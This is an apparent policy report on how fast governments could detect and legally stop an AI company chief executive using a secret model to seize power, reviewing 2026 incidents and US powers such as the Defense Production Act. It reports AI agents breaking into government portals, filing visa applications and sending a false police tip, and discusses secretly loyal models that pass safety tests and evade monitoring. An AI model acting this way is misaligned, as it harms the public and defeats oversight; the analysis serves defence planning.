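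5. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the incident low in impact, informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, and took the portal offline.
6. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September, as did Australia's AI Safety Institute.

OpenAI took 84 days to tell the government about the breach, going by the usual dates of 18 June for the breach and 10 September for the disclosure. It didn't notice the breach for the first 55 days. It spent the other 29 "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) notes that OpenAI has since said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The government then took five days to confirm the flaw and another four to tell the prime minister's office.

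### Anthropic's test agents

Anthropic began to search its records in July 2026, after OpenAI's disclosure. It found the 20 visa applications in late September and reported them to the State Department on 8 October. TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, citing Axios, dates one application to May and 19 to August. The August applications therefore went unreported for five to ten weeks, and the May one for more than four months. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the 19 to August 2025, but this is probably a mistake, since MeriTalk reports that the New York Times puts all 20 between May and August 2026.

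On 18 July, another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. PJ Media reports that Anthropic found the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that. A spam filter had caught the tip, so no detective spent time on it.

The Super Intelligence Force responded quickly once it knew about the incidents. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, reports that Anthropic briefed the Force on Friday 9 October and that the Force issued a warning to the whole industry the same day. But Anthropic had already investigated and explained the incidents, and the Force's response was only a statement.

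### The export order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to a newly released frontier model with an order under export-control law, three days after the release. It was probably quick for several reasons:

- The company had announced the model, so officials did not have to find out that it existed.
- The announcement described what the model could do, which left less for them to investigate.
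- The executive branch could issue the order without asking a court or Congress first.
- Officials could reverse the order if it turned out to be a mistake.

A government could realistically reverse its own intervention against a company. According to The Straits Times, the Trump administration blocked new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic on national security grounds earlier in 2026, then accepted the companies' assurances and let them release the models.

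Officials would have few of these advantages against a secret plot. The company would not announce that it had a private copy of a model, and officials might first have to prove the copy existed. They could still use the same kind of order if they were worried enough to restrict the company before they understood everything.

### A plot that takes 60 days

Suppose a plot can no longer be stopped 60 days after its first sign. If the government takes 84 days to learn of it, as Australia did with the Medicare breach, it will find out 24 days too late. Faster decisions or stronger powers would make no difference, because detection alone would take longer than 60 days.

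OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August and could have reported it that day. Detection would then have taken 55 days, and Services Australia would still have needed five more to confirm the flaw. The total of 60 days would have been slightly too long even if the government had then decided and acted at once.

Combining stages from the other cases gives a rough range of 13 days to about ten months. In the fast combination, officials hear of the trouble after five days and learn its source after another five, as with Hugging Face, then decide and act in three, as with the export order. In the slow combination, detection takes 84 days, recognition takes five, and decision takes seven months, the time the Federal Reserve spent on its enforcement action against Silicon Valley Bank. No real case followed either combination. Detection and decision account for nearly all of the difference between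 the two.

A chief executive who notices investigators could also speed up his plans, as the Turkish plotters did, so a government that has used 40 of its 60 days may have far fewer than 20 left.

### Why officials are slow

#### Reliance on the company's account

OpenAI wrote to Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data or kept access. Eight days later, the responsible minister received a first written briefing on the incident, which relied largely on OpenAI's account and repeated these assurances in almost the same words. The agency's staff were still checking their logs to see whether the model had done only what OpenAI had described.

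Outsiders sometimes add information. Transluce, one of OpenAI's outside evaluators, revealed in September that the company's agents had hacked American as well as Australian government websites, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). But Conrad Stosz, a former head of CAISI who now works at Transluce, told the AP that the companies want to choose their evaluators and set the terms of the audits themselves.

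#### Unclear jurisdiction

The Medicare breach was a security flaw, an AI incident and possibly a crime, and a different part of the Australian government was responsible for each. On the ninth day, a member of the minister's staff texted to ask whether anyone had involved the AI Safety Institute, and nobody had. Ministers also set up a task force to examine whether OpenAI had broken the law and whether the law suited such cases.

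The United States has the same problem on a larger scale. In October Anthropic had to notify the State Department, the Philadelphia police, the White House and other federal, state and local agencies. If one of them had received a report of a plot, it might not have known that another held more evidence of it. The Super Intelligence Force could combine such reports, but only if it received them.

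#### Fear of overreaction

Officials know that most alarms are false, and they can expect criticism if they damage a successful company by mistake. Waiting can be safer for an official's career even when it is worse for the public. A regulator who closes a healthy bank has made an obvious error, while responsibility for closing a failing bank too late is usually spread among many people. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors wanted more proof before they acted, and by the time the proof was beyond dispute, customers had seen it too.

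This fear would probably be stronger with a frontier AI company, whose collapse could hurt the stock market and help China.

#### Courts

Investigators with enough evidence can get a search warrant in hours. Enforcing an order that restrains a company is slower, because the company can ask a federal judge to suspend it. An emergency suspension usually lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it by another 14. Those 28 days would be almost half of a 60-day plot, and a longer suspension may follow while the case continues. A judge who sees strong evidence of an imminent attack may refuse to suspend the order, but the government would need that evidence ready at the first hearing.

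### Whether an open attack would draw a faster response

All the AI incidents in the table looked like accidents, and officials treated them that way. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact of the Medicare breach "relatively minor", as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports. The slow responses may therefore be weak evidence of how a government would respond to a company that openly attacked it.

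There is good evidence that officials can recognise an obvious emergency or crime and decide what to do very quickly. Regulators hesitated over Silicon Valley Bank for 16 months, but closed it within a day of the run. The Turkish government fought back within hours of seeing soldiers on the bridges. The FBI arrested the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI's conference room nine days after his colleagues found the device.

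However, the plotter chooses when to attack openly, and a sensible one would wait until the attack was likely to work. If the first open move comes two days before the point of no return, a government that responds in three days is too late. Regulators responded quickly to the run on Silicon Valley Bank, and the bank still failed. They could protect its depositors afterwards because the government can always create more dollars, but after a successful power grab, the officials who would have to repair the damage may no longer be in charge.

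A chief executive who had ordered a break-in could also plausibly describe it as a test that went wrong, because AI companies reported so many escaped agents in 2026. Officials have heard that explanation several times, and as far as anyone knows it was true each time. They would need the company's records to check whether it was true again.

Governments could save time by leaving the question of intent until later. Jay Clayton has taken a step in this direction by rejecting the idea that a company can escape responsibility because its agents acted on their own. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he told an interviewer, according to MeriTalk. If the government demanded the logs after every serious intrusion by an AI agent, whether or not it looked like an accident, it could start looking for a plot without first accusing anyone.

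### Reporting deadlines

The deadlines in California and New York start when a company discovers an incident, so they shorten only part of the delay. In the Medicare case, California's rule would have cut OpenAI's 29 days of checking to 15, and New York's would have cut them to 72 hours. Including the 55 days before the discovery and the five days Services Australia needed to confirm the flaw, the total would have been 75 days under California's rule and 63 under New York's, both too long to stop a plot that took 60 days.

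Companies could save more time by noticing incidents sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic found most of theirs by searching old records, which they began doing only after the Hugging Face attack. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, Anthropic has since built software to detect and block this kind of behaviour automatically. If companies had to run such software on all internal use and send serious alerts to an outside body and their own managers at the same time, detection could take hours. A chief executive would also find it harder to suppress an alert, though he could still try to run a model where the software did not monitor it.

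Governments would need to be ready for reports of a crisis inside a company. Services Australia's security centre works around the clock, but its staff checked the public inbox once a day, and a message that arrived before dawn on Thursday waited until Friday afternoon. An emergency contact who is always on duty and knows which agencies to call would cost little.

### Triggers agreed in advance

Officials can shorten the decision stage by agreeing in advance how they will respond to specific events. For example, American law requires bank regulators to step in when a bank's capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs its losses, falls below set levels. But Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank met the capital requirements shortly before they failed, so the law did not require regulators to step in.

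GAO says the two failures may cost the deposit insurance fund about $22.5 billion. It recommends adding triggers for earlier action, based on warning signs such as poor management or heavy exposure to interest rates. Regulators had considered such triggers before but had not adopted them. The FDIC has since tightened its procedures, and examiners must now consider tougher measures when a problem persists, as Signature's examiners did in 2022. But Reg Report's *Delay in taking early action against failed banks* (2024) quotes GAO's objection that examiners still don't have to take those measures.

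The same distinction would matter for an AI company. A useful trigger would be something an honest company rarely does, such as refusing to hand over access logs, running its strongest model without logs or suddenly shutting out an embedded evaluator. The first response should be automatic and cause little disruption, so that officials could tolerate a few false alarms. For example, the company's cloud provider could have to preserve all records, and the company could have to let investigators see them within 24 hours. Officials would use their power to stop a training run or seize a data centre only if the records confirmed their suspicions.

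People plotting to seize power would still try to avoid any trigger for a government response that they knew about. Officials could publish the rules but vary the timing of inspections, so that the plotters could not plan around them.

### Early-warning methods from bank supervision

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes a system for internal deployment, modelled on the bank rules governments adopted after the 2008 financial crisis. Company staff, contractors, independent researchers and government testers would send reports in a standard format to a government clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would sort them by severity and pass them to groups of experts on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, or theft and sabotage of models. Each group would have an emergency plan, such as isolating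 a network or revoking access, and would take extreme cases to the National Security Council, the US president's main forum for security decisions.

This could considerably shorten the time governments take to recognize a crisis and decide what to do, because the clearinghouse would know who should look at a report and the experts would already have debated how to respond. Mehta's list of things to report includes insider threats and backdoors in models, so it could cover a secret loyalty, unlike the definition of a control incident that American agencies published in October.

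The other half of the proposal sets safety requirements for each model with three measurements. One of them, effective compute-at-risk, estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the computing power used to train the model, *A* is its autonomy and *R* is its reach, the share of users and other systems it could affect. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1. Mehta also counts the hours that experts have spent attacking the model, giving less weight to testers who lack independence or full access. An hour through an ordinary public interface counts a fifth as much as an hour with full access. The third measurement, the alignment robustness score, shows how consistently the model follows its safety rules under pressure.

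These measurements suit accidents better than plots. Suppose a company has released a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, with an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.8. Its score is 4 × 10²⁵. The chief executive has a private model trained with ten times as much computing power and an autonomy of 0.9, but only four people use it, so its reach is 0.01. Its score is 9 × 10²⁴, less than a quarter of the public model's. Mehta suggests a minimum reach for very capable models, and a minimum of 0.05 would put the private model slightly ahead. But the clearinghouse would first have to know that the model existed. A model with a secret loyalty might also get an excellent robustness score, because it would follow its rules with everyone except the person it was loyal to.

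Mehta acknowledges that the system would start as a voluntary pilot and that the two Commerce Department offices running it would have no power to demand incident reports. The paper assumes that companies comply and leaves noncompliance for future work. It also points out that nobody can audit AI capabilities the way bank supervisors audit a balance sheet, or fix an AI disaster with money the way a central bank can rescue a failing financial system.

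A government could use a clearinghouse's safety reports to spy on companies or punish the ones it dislikes. To reduce this risk, Mehta proposes limiting by law what officials may do with the reports, keeping model weights and user data out of them, and having the system expire unless Congress renews it.

The proposal also includes exercises in which officials and companies practise for emergencies, such as an insider using a company's internal AI agent to steal data. Participants measure how long they take to assess the report and contain the damage. Governments could start these exercises without a new law. They would learn most from one in which the chief executive is the suspect, managers give false answers and officials have to find the records themselves.

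## What the Defense Production Act allows

Even a government that reacts quickly needs legal authority to act. One possible source is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, early in the Korean War, to let the president direct industry towards military needs. Congress has since renewed parts of the act at least 53 times and widened its definition of "national defense", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The definition now covers homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, so officials could probably argue that it includes stopping a plot against the state.

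Only Titles I, III and VII of the Act's original seven remain in force, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. Title II, which Congress let expire in 1953, allowed the government to requisition equipment and would have been the obvious way to seize a company's chips.

### Title I: priorities and allocations

Title I contains the Act's powers to compel companies. Its main section, in the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, gives the president these powers:

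- *Priority.* He can require companies to perform contracts that he deems "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" before any others.
- *Compelled acceptance.* To secure that priority, he can make anyone he finds capable of the work accept the contract.
- *Allocation.* He can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" in whatever manner, and on whatever conditions, he thinks national defence requires.

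The priority power excludes contracts of employment, so officials could not use it to draft a company's engineers.

Agencies routinely use their priority power. They put a rating on a contract, and the supplier must fill that rated order before its unrated ones. The two ratings are DO and DX, and DX orders come before DO orders. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government used rated orders to get masks and ventilators made on its own timetable.

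Allocation is much rarer. During the Korean War the government used it to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian production. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites a finding by James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, that governments have barely used allocation since. Under the Act, the president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that he can't otherwise meet the government's needs without causing civilians real hardship.

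Anyone who wilfully disobeys a Title I order risks a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. The fine is too small to deter a frontier AI company, but the prison term might worry its managers. The government can also ask a federal court to order compliance, and a company that disobeys the court's order is in contempt.

The best-known court cases under the Act concern who pays when government work disrupts private business. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), Eastern sued over jets that arrived late because the manufacturer had put military orders first during the Vietnam War. A federal appeals court held that the Act could excuse the delay even if officials had only made informal requests. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the Act protects a company from liability but doesn't oblige the government to reimburse it. These rulings would make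 it hard for other customers to sue a company that obeyed an order, but they don't settle how far the government can go against a company that refuses.

### Orders a company may refuse

The Commerce Department's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), let a company refuse a rated order if the buyer won't meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for an item it doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform. The company can also refuse an order for something it makes only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for that item in the past two years.

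The own-use rule fits an unreleased model well. If a chief executive kept a private model that the company had never sold, the company could say it had no obligation to supply it. But the Commerce Department could overrule the company, because all these grounds for refusal apply only if the department doesn't direct otherwise.

GE Aerospace's *Requirement 218 Rated Orders* (2012), a notice to its suppliers, gives them 15 working days to answer a DO order and ten to answer a DX order. For emergency orders, the rules allow the government to demand an answer in as little as six hours.

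### Title III: money for production

Title III lets the president offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to increase the supply of things the military needs. President Trump used it on 22 October 2026, when he determined that petroleum production and refining were essential to national defence. The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports that this allows him to give financial incentives for pipelines, fuel storage and other oil-related work. According to Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026), the determination also waived some of the Act's usual requirements.

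The government can gain some influence over a company by offering it money. The Institute for Law & AI suggests attaching conditions to Title III contracts, which could include reporting duties. The government can also buy shares, as when the Defense Department agreed in July 2025 to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare-earths mining company. That deal positioned the department to become the company's largest shareholder. A large shareholder can ask management difficult questions and vote against directors.

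A stake in a frontier AI company would cost far more. If the company were worth $1 trillion, a 15 per cent stake would cost $150 billion, about five times the $30.4 billion that the Defense Department requested for all its work under the Act in fiscal year 2027. The company would also have to agree to sell.

### Title VII: information and agreements

Title VII allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when he needs it to enforce or administer the Act. He can also inspect premises and take sworn testimony. The maximum fine for refusing is $10,000, and officials must usually keep what they learn confidential. The Commerce Department has mostly used the power to survey industries that matter to defence. It last surveyed the AI industry in 1994.

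Another section lets companies, with the president's approval, make voluntary agreements and gives them a defence against antitrust suits over what they do under them. AI companies could use it to share safety information or agree on a pace for larger training runs. It might also help rivals compare suspicions about one another, but a company plotting to seize power could stay out, or join to learn what the others knew.

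### The reporting duty of 2023

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the first use of the Act to regulate AI companies. It told the Commerce Department to collect continuing reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, the most powerful models. They had to report:

- their training activities, and how they protected them against theft and sabotage;
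- who owned and held the model weights, and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find dangerous behaviour.

The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that California later adopted. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and capacity. Commerce had begun requiring reports by late January 2024, and in September it proposed a rule that would have made them quarterly. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

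Critics argued that the Act "is about production… not restriction". The Institute for Law & AI considers that argument legally dubious but agrees that Biden's use of the Act was unusual. Earlier surveys captured an industry's condition at a single point in time, whereas Biden's order required reports indefinitely and in peacetime. No court ruled on the question before Trump revoked the order.

The 2023 reporting duty would have been more useful against a plot than the voluntary framework of 2026, because it applied once a company planned to train a model, whether or not the company released it. Unless the company lied, officials would have known about the private model in the earlier example, but not how the chief executive was using it.

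### The threat to Anthropic

On Tuesday 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Dario Amodei and threatened to invoke the Act if Anthropic did not accept the Pentagon's terms by Friday. Anthropic's contract barred the Pentagon from using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon had agreed to those limits, but in January Hegseth had ordered that, within 180 days, all its AI contracts permit "any lawful use".

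Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I. He says the Pentagon might have been demanding either the same model without the contractual limits or a model retrained to remove its own safety restrictions.

#### The same model on different terms

The government would argue that it wanted the existing product, since Claude's weights and abilities would stay the same and only the contract would change. It could rely on the priority power, or on the allocation power, which lets the president set the conditions on which a company provides a service.

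Anthropic would answer that the limits are part of its product and that it offers nobody a Claude without them, so the order would be for a new product. Baker notes that some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), believe they can force companies to make products they don't ordinarily supply, but he argues that if Congress had meant this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". Courts have also become more sceptical of such claims. Under the major questions doctrine, they expect clear authorisation from Congress before the executive uses a power of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court recently relied on this doctrine when it struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

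Charlie Bullock, another lawyer who has studied how the Act applies to AI, told Rozenshtein's readers that neither case is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording on allocation arguably favours the government.

#### A retrained model

An order to retrain Claude would be harder to defend, since a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could point out that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item. But courts have been reluctant to make companies build things against their will. When the FBI wanted Apple to write software to unlock iPhones in 2015 and 2016, a magistrate judge in New York refused to order it, because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The government would have a stronger position under the Defense Production Act than the FBI had under the All Writs Act, which only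 fills gaps in court procedure. Anthropic could also claim that the First Amendment protects training a model as a form of expression, which is an unsettled question.

#### Why the order never came

Anthropic held out, and the Defense Department instead designated it a supply-chain risk, which shuts a supplier out of defence work. It is uncertain why Hegseth dropped the order, but one likely reason is that it would have gone straight to court, whereas the department could stop buying from Anthropic without a judge's approval. Bullock expected Anthropic to comply under protest, because disobedience is a crime, and to ask immediately for a temporary restraining order, which judges can grant within days.

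The threat may also have been more effective than the order. Baker observes that a power officials might use is sometimes enough to get a company to negotiate. Other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. But a threat works only on a company that has something to lose by fighting, and a chief executive who expects to control the government in two months may agree to anything without intending to comply.

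Rozenshtein also points out that Hegseth's positions were hard to reconcile, since calling a company a supply-chain risk is odd when its technology is so essential that the government must compel access to it. Officials trying to stop a company from seizing power would want it to do less, whereas the Act mainly helps them get more from it.

### Three orders to a company under suspicion

Suppose officials have a credible tip that a chief executive is using an unreleased model to prepare a power grab, and they consider three orders under the Act. The times below are rough estimates, except the response periods for rated orders.

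| Order | Power | Support in the text | If the company complies | If it resists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over records | Title VII | Strong, if officials need them to administer the Act | Days to weeks | Weeks to months |
| Give the government all its computing capacity | Title I, priority or allocation | Strong against a cloud provider, weaker against the AI company | Hours to three weeks | Several weeks |
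| Stop running the model | Title I, allocation | Arguable | Days | A judge could suspend the order within days |

#### Hand over records

The wording of Title VII easily covers a demand for access logs, but officials would have to explain how the logs help them administer the Act, perhaps as part of a study of the country's AI computing capacity. The company's lawyers would argue that this was a criminal investigation disguised as a survey. Courts usually enforce a subpoena if the inquiry is within the agency's authority and the demand is reasonable and relevant, so the government would have a fair chance of getting the logs. However, a judge who suspected a pretext could narrow the demand or reject it.

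A demand to the company would warn its chief executive, as an FBI subpoena would, so officials might again prefer to send it to the company's cloud provider instead. Title VII allows this because the power covers "any person". The provider would know which chips were running and when, though perhaps not what the users typed. If it cooperated, officials could have the records within days.

#### Give the government all its computing capacity

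The government could place a DX order for the use of every chip the company runs on. If the company sells access to its models but doesn't rent out computers, it could object that it doesn't provide that service. A cloud provider couldn't make that objection, so if the company rents its chips, officials could place the order with the provider instead. The provider would have to serve the government first and could cut off the AI company, and the Act would protect the provider if the AI company sued.

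This is probably the strongest way to use the Act to restrain an AI company, because it relies on the ordinary priority power. It has practical drawbacks:

- The government would have to pay. At an illustrative $2 per chip per hour, 100,000 chips would cost $144 million for 30 days.
- Money might not be available at once. The temporary funding law in force until 11 December 2026, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), generally forbids the Defense Department to start projects that had no funding the year before.
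- Some companies own their data centres. Officials would then need the company to accept the order, or would have to use the allocation power.
- A handful of servers can run a copy of a model, so the plotter would need only a few chips that the order had missed.

The order might also look like an abuse if the government had no use for so many chips, because the company could argue that officials did not need them for national defence.

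#### Stop running the model

Title I does not explicitly say that the president can forbid a company to use its own product. Officials would have to argue that an order to stop allocates facilities or sets a condition on their use. The company would go to court the same day to ask for the order to be suspended. Evidence strong enough to make the judge refuse would probably also be enough to arrest the chief executive, which would stop him more directly. The order would matter most when the evidence was still too weak for an arrest, but a judge would also be most likely to block it then.

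### Whether a law about production can stop a company

The Institute for Law & AI describes two ways the government might use Title I to restrain AI development. It could allocate scarce chips only to companies that met its safety requirements, or order the rest to prioritize other work over dangerous models. The institute calls this "an unprecedentedly aggressive use of Title I" and thinks it unlikely. It adds that during the pandemic the government used the priority power to increase production, never to prevent it.

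There are precedents for using allocation powers to restrain companies, though not close ones. In April 2020 FEMA used the allocation power to stop companies from exporting certain masks and gloves without its approval. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered most gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could move to more useful metals. It acted under a wartime statute with allocation wording very similar to Title I's, and in 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that the government did not owe the mine owners compensation. Both orders restricted companies in order to send scarce resources elsewhere, whereas officials who shut down a dangerous model would only want to stop it from running.

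The Commerce Department already claims some power to stop companies. Its rules, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as the *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, let it issue a type of allocation order called a directive, which can require a company to stop producing an item or using particular facilities. But the same rules reserve allocation for cases where supply is too short for priority orders to meet defence needs, or where those orders would badly disrupt the economy, and officials must first prepare a written plan. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies on ambiguous statutes, so judges can decide for themselves whether the department has read the Act correctly.

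A court would therefore probably look closely at what the government wanted the chips for. Advanced chips are scarce, and an order that moved them from a suspect company to the NSA's cyber defences would resemble the orders of 1942 and 2020. An order that left them idle would be much harder to defend, even if the danger were greater. Officials who wanted to use the Act this way would do well to have defence work ready for the chips before issuing the order.

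### Expiry on 11 December 2026

The Act may not be in force when officials need it. Its main powers were due to end on 30 September 2026, but Congress extended them to 11 December in a temporary funding law that Trump signed on 2 September (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). As of early December, Congress had apparently not extended them again. The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) predicted that lawmakers would choose between a large year-end package, another short extension into early 2027 and a mixture of the two, and did not rule out a partial government shutdown.

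The powers could lapse again, as they did for about six weeks in October and November 2025. Someone with a 60-day plan to seize power could start it just before such a gap. During a lapse, the president could not issue new orders under Title I, but the Act's protection for companies that obeyed earlier orders and its section on voluntary agreements would remain in force. Earlier renewals lasted longer, with extensions of five years in 2014 and six in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*.

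Short extensions give Congress frequent chances to change the Act, and some people want to narrow it. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) calls the Act "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". In April 2026, a House committee voted 41–0 for H.R. 7688, which would extend the Act to September 2031 and raise the fine for withholding information to $100,000. The bill would also limit the president's use of Title I to a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency.

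A president could satisfy the emergency rule by signing a declaration of national emergency. But he must publish the declaration, so a company's chief executive might see it before any order arrived. The bill would also bar officials from using Title VII to obtain sensitive personal information, defined broadly enough to include facts that could cause substantial embarrassment if disclosed. Logs showing which executive ran which model, and what he asked it to do, might well qualify.

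## Other legal powers to restrain or take over an AI company

The Defense Production Act is mainly for getting companies to produce things. To stop a company, officials can use several other laws, none of which expires in December. The table lists them roughly by how soon they could take effect, with estimated times that assume officials have their evidence ready.

| Power | Who uses it | Trigger | Earliest effect | Does it reach a model used only inside the company? |
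|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest, search and seizure | FBI, usually with a judge's warrant | Probable cause that someone has committed a crime | Hours | Yes |
| Export order | Commerce Department | A national security or foreign policy reason | Hours to days | Only use by foreigners, including foreign staff |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | President | A declared emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad | Hours to days | Only through a foreign link |
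| Section 606(c) of the Communications Act | President | A proclaimed war, threat of war or national emergency | Hours to days | Doubtful |
| Insurrection Act | President | Resistance that the courts and police can't overcome | Hours to days | Yes, to enforce other laws |
| Supply-chain risk designation | Head of an agency, such as the defence secretary | A risk that someone will manipulate technology the agency uses | Days | No |
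| Injunction | Judge, at the government's request | A likely breach of certain laws | Days to weeks | Yes, if the breach involves the model |
| Civil racketeering suit | Judge, at the Justice Department's request | A pattern of serious crimes | Months to years | Yes |

### The first hours

#### Arrests and searches

Criminal law is the quickest power that fully covers internal deployment. A chief executive who uses a model to break into a defence contractor faces the same charge whether or not his company sells that model.

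FBI agents can arrest someone without a warrant if they have probable cause to believe he has committed a federal felony. A judge must normally review such an arrest within 48 hours, and prosecutors can ask to keep the suspect in custody until trial.

The obvious charge for a planned coup is seditious conspiracy, which carries up to 20 years in prison. But it applies only if the plotters intend to use force, so a plan that relied on money, persuasion and blackmail might not qualify. No court has decided whether disabling a government's computers counts as force. Prosecutors have also been slow to use the charge. They brought it against the leader of the Oath Keepers militia in January 2022, a year after the attack on the Capitol.

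Computer crime is easier to prove. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into someone else's computer, or to attempt or conspire to do so. It would not usually cover an executive's use of his own company's machines, whatever his purpose. If he sold the armed forces a model with a secret loyalty, prosecutors could charge fraud, and perhaps a wartime-era offence of deliberately making defective defence material to obstruct national defence.

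Arresting the executive would not stop his AI agents, which could carry on with their last instructions, so federal agents would also need a search warrant for the data centre. A judge can approve one by telephone, and it can cover property used, or intended for use, in a crime, which would include the servers running the model. There is also a precedent for changing software on private machines. In April 2021 a federal judge in Texas let the FBI delete hackers' tools from hundreds of privately owned email servers without asking the owners first.

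The main weakness of criminal law is that a plot may involve no provable crime until late. Training a secret loyalty into a model that nobody outside the company has used may not break any federal law, and keeping the best model private doesn't.

#### Export orders

The Commerce Department controls exports of goods, software and technical data that matter to national security. Under its rules, even showing a controlled item to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export, the Institute for Law & AI explains. The department can impose some restrictions by writing to a company to say that a particular action now needs a licence. Such decisions are hard for companies to challenge because Congress exempted most of them from the ordinary law on court review of agencies. The controls generally don't cover software that anyone may download.

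An American executive who uses an American model in the United States exports nothing, so export controls would not stop him. An export order could stop the company's foreign researchers from using the same model while the executive and his American aides kept their access. This might make a plot harder to detect, because the people shut out would include some who could have noticed it.

#### The president's emergency powers

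The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president freeze property and forbid transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. He must first declare an emergency over an unusual threat that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. The Institute for Law & AI ranks the act among the more promising existing powers over frontier AI, but its memo is about overseeing the technology in general. To use the act against a domestic plot, officials would need a foreign connection. *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Anthropic, for example, has investors from Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The government might be able to freeze such a stake, but the stake wouldn't make the chief executive a foreign threat.

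Courts have also become stricter about this act. In 2020 judges blocked orders against the Chinese-owned app TikTok, partly because the act doesn't let the president restrict the exchange of information. In February 2026 the Supreme Court rejected Trump's emergency tariffs, which rested on the same act. Endrias and Rozenshtein note that three of the justices who rejected them saw no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency laws.

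Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close radio stations or have the government run them after he proclaims a war, a threat of war or a national emergency. Some lawyers have wondered whether the section could apply to data centres, since it mentions devices that emit electromagnetic radiation, as computers do. But the president can close such devices only if they are suitable for navigation over more than five miles. A neighbouring provision on wire communication might cover a data centre's network links, but only in a war or under threat of one. Cutting those links could stop an attack on outside systems, but the AI model would keep running inside the data centre.

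The Insurrection Act would matter if the company resisted. It lets the president use soldiers to enforce federal law when rebellion or unlawful obstruction makes it impracticable to do so through the courts. The president must first issue a proclamation ordering the offenders to disperse. The act gives soldiers no new grounds for shutting down a model, so the government would still need a warrant, a court order or a crime in progress. Courts have traditionally left it to the president to judge whether the act's conditions exist, so a president could act quickly, but could also act on a false alarm or without any sign of a threat.

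### The first weeks and after

A federal judge can issue an injunction ordering a company to stop doing something while a case continues. The Justice Department can ask for one against several kinds of fraud, including conspiracies to obstruct the government by deceit, and the FTC can ask for one against deceptive or unfair business practices. Neither has to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, so an injunction is useful when the evidence is not yet strong enough for a conviction.

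An injunction can also apply to software that is already running. In April 2011 a judge in Connecticut let the FBI take over the servers that controlled Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers, and send the malicious program an instruction to stop. Coreflood's operators had no lawyers in court to oppose the order, but an AI company would. A chief executive who expected to control the government soon might also ignore the judge, and federal marshals would then have to enforce the order.

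The government could remove a company's leaders through a racketeering suit, without owning the company. Racketeering laws allow judges to bar people from running an organisation through which they have committed a pattern of crimes. In 1988 the Justice Department sued the leaders of the Teamsters union over their ties to organised crime. They settled in 1989, and court-appointed officials supervised the union for about 25 years. Such a suit would be too slow to stop a 60-day plot, but it could keep the plotters from returning to the company afterwards.

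### The two designations of Anthropic

The government used several powers against AI companies in 2026, though none of the cases involved a suspected power grab. The first case arose from the dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it.

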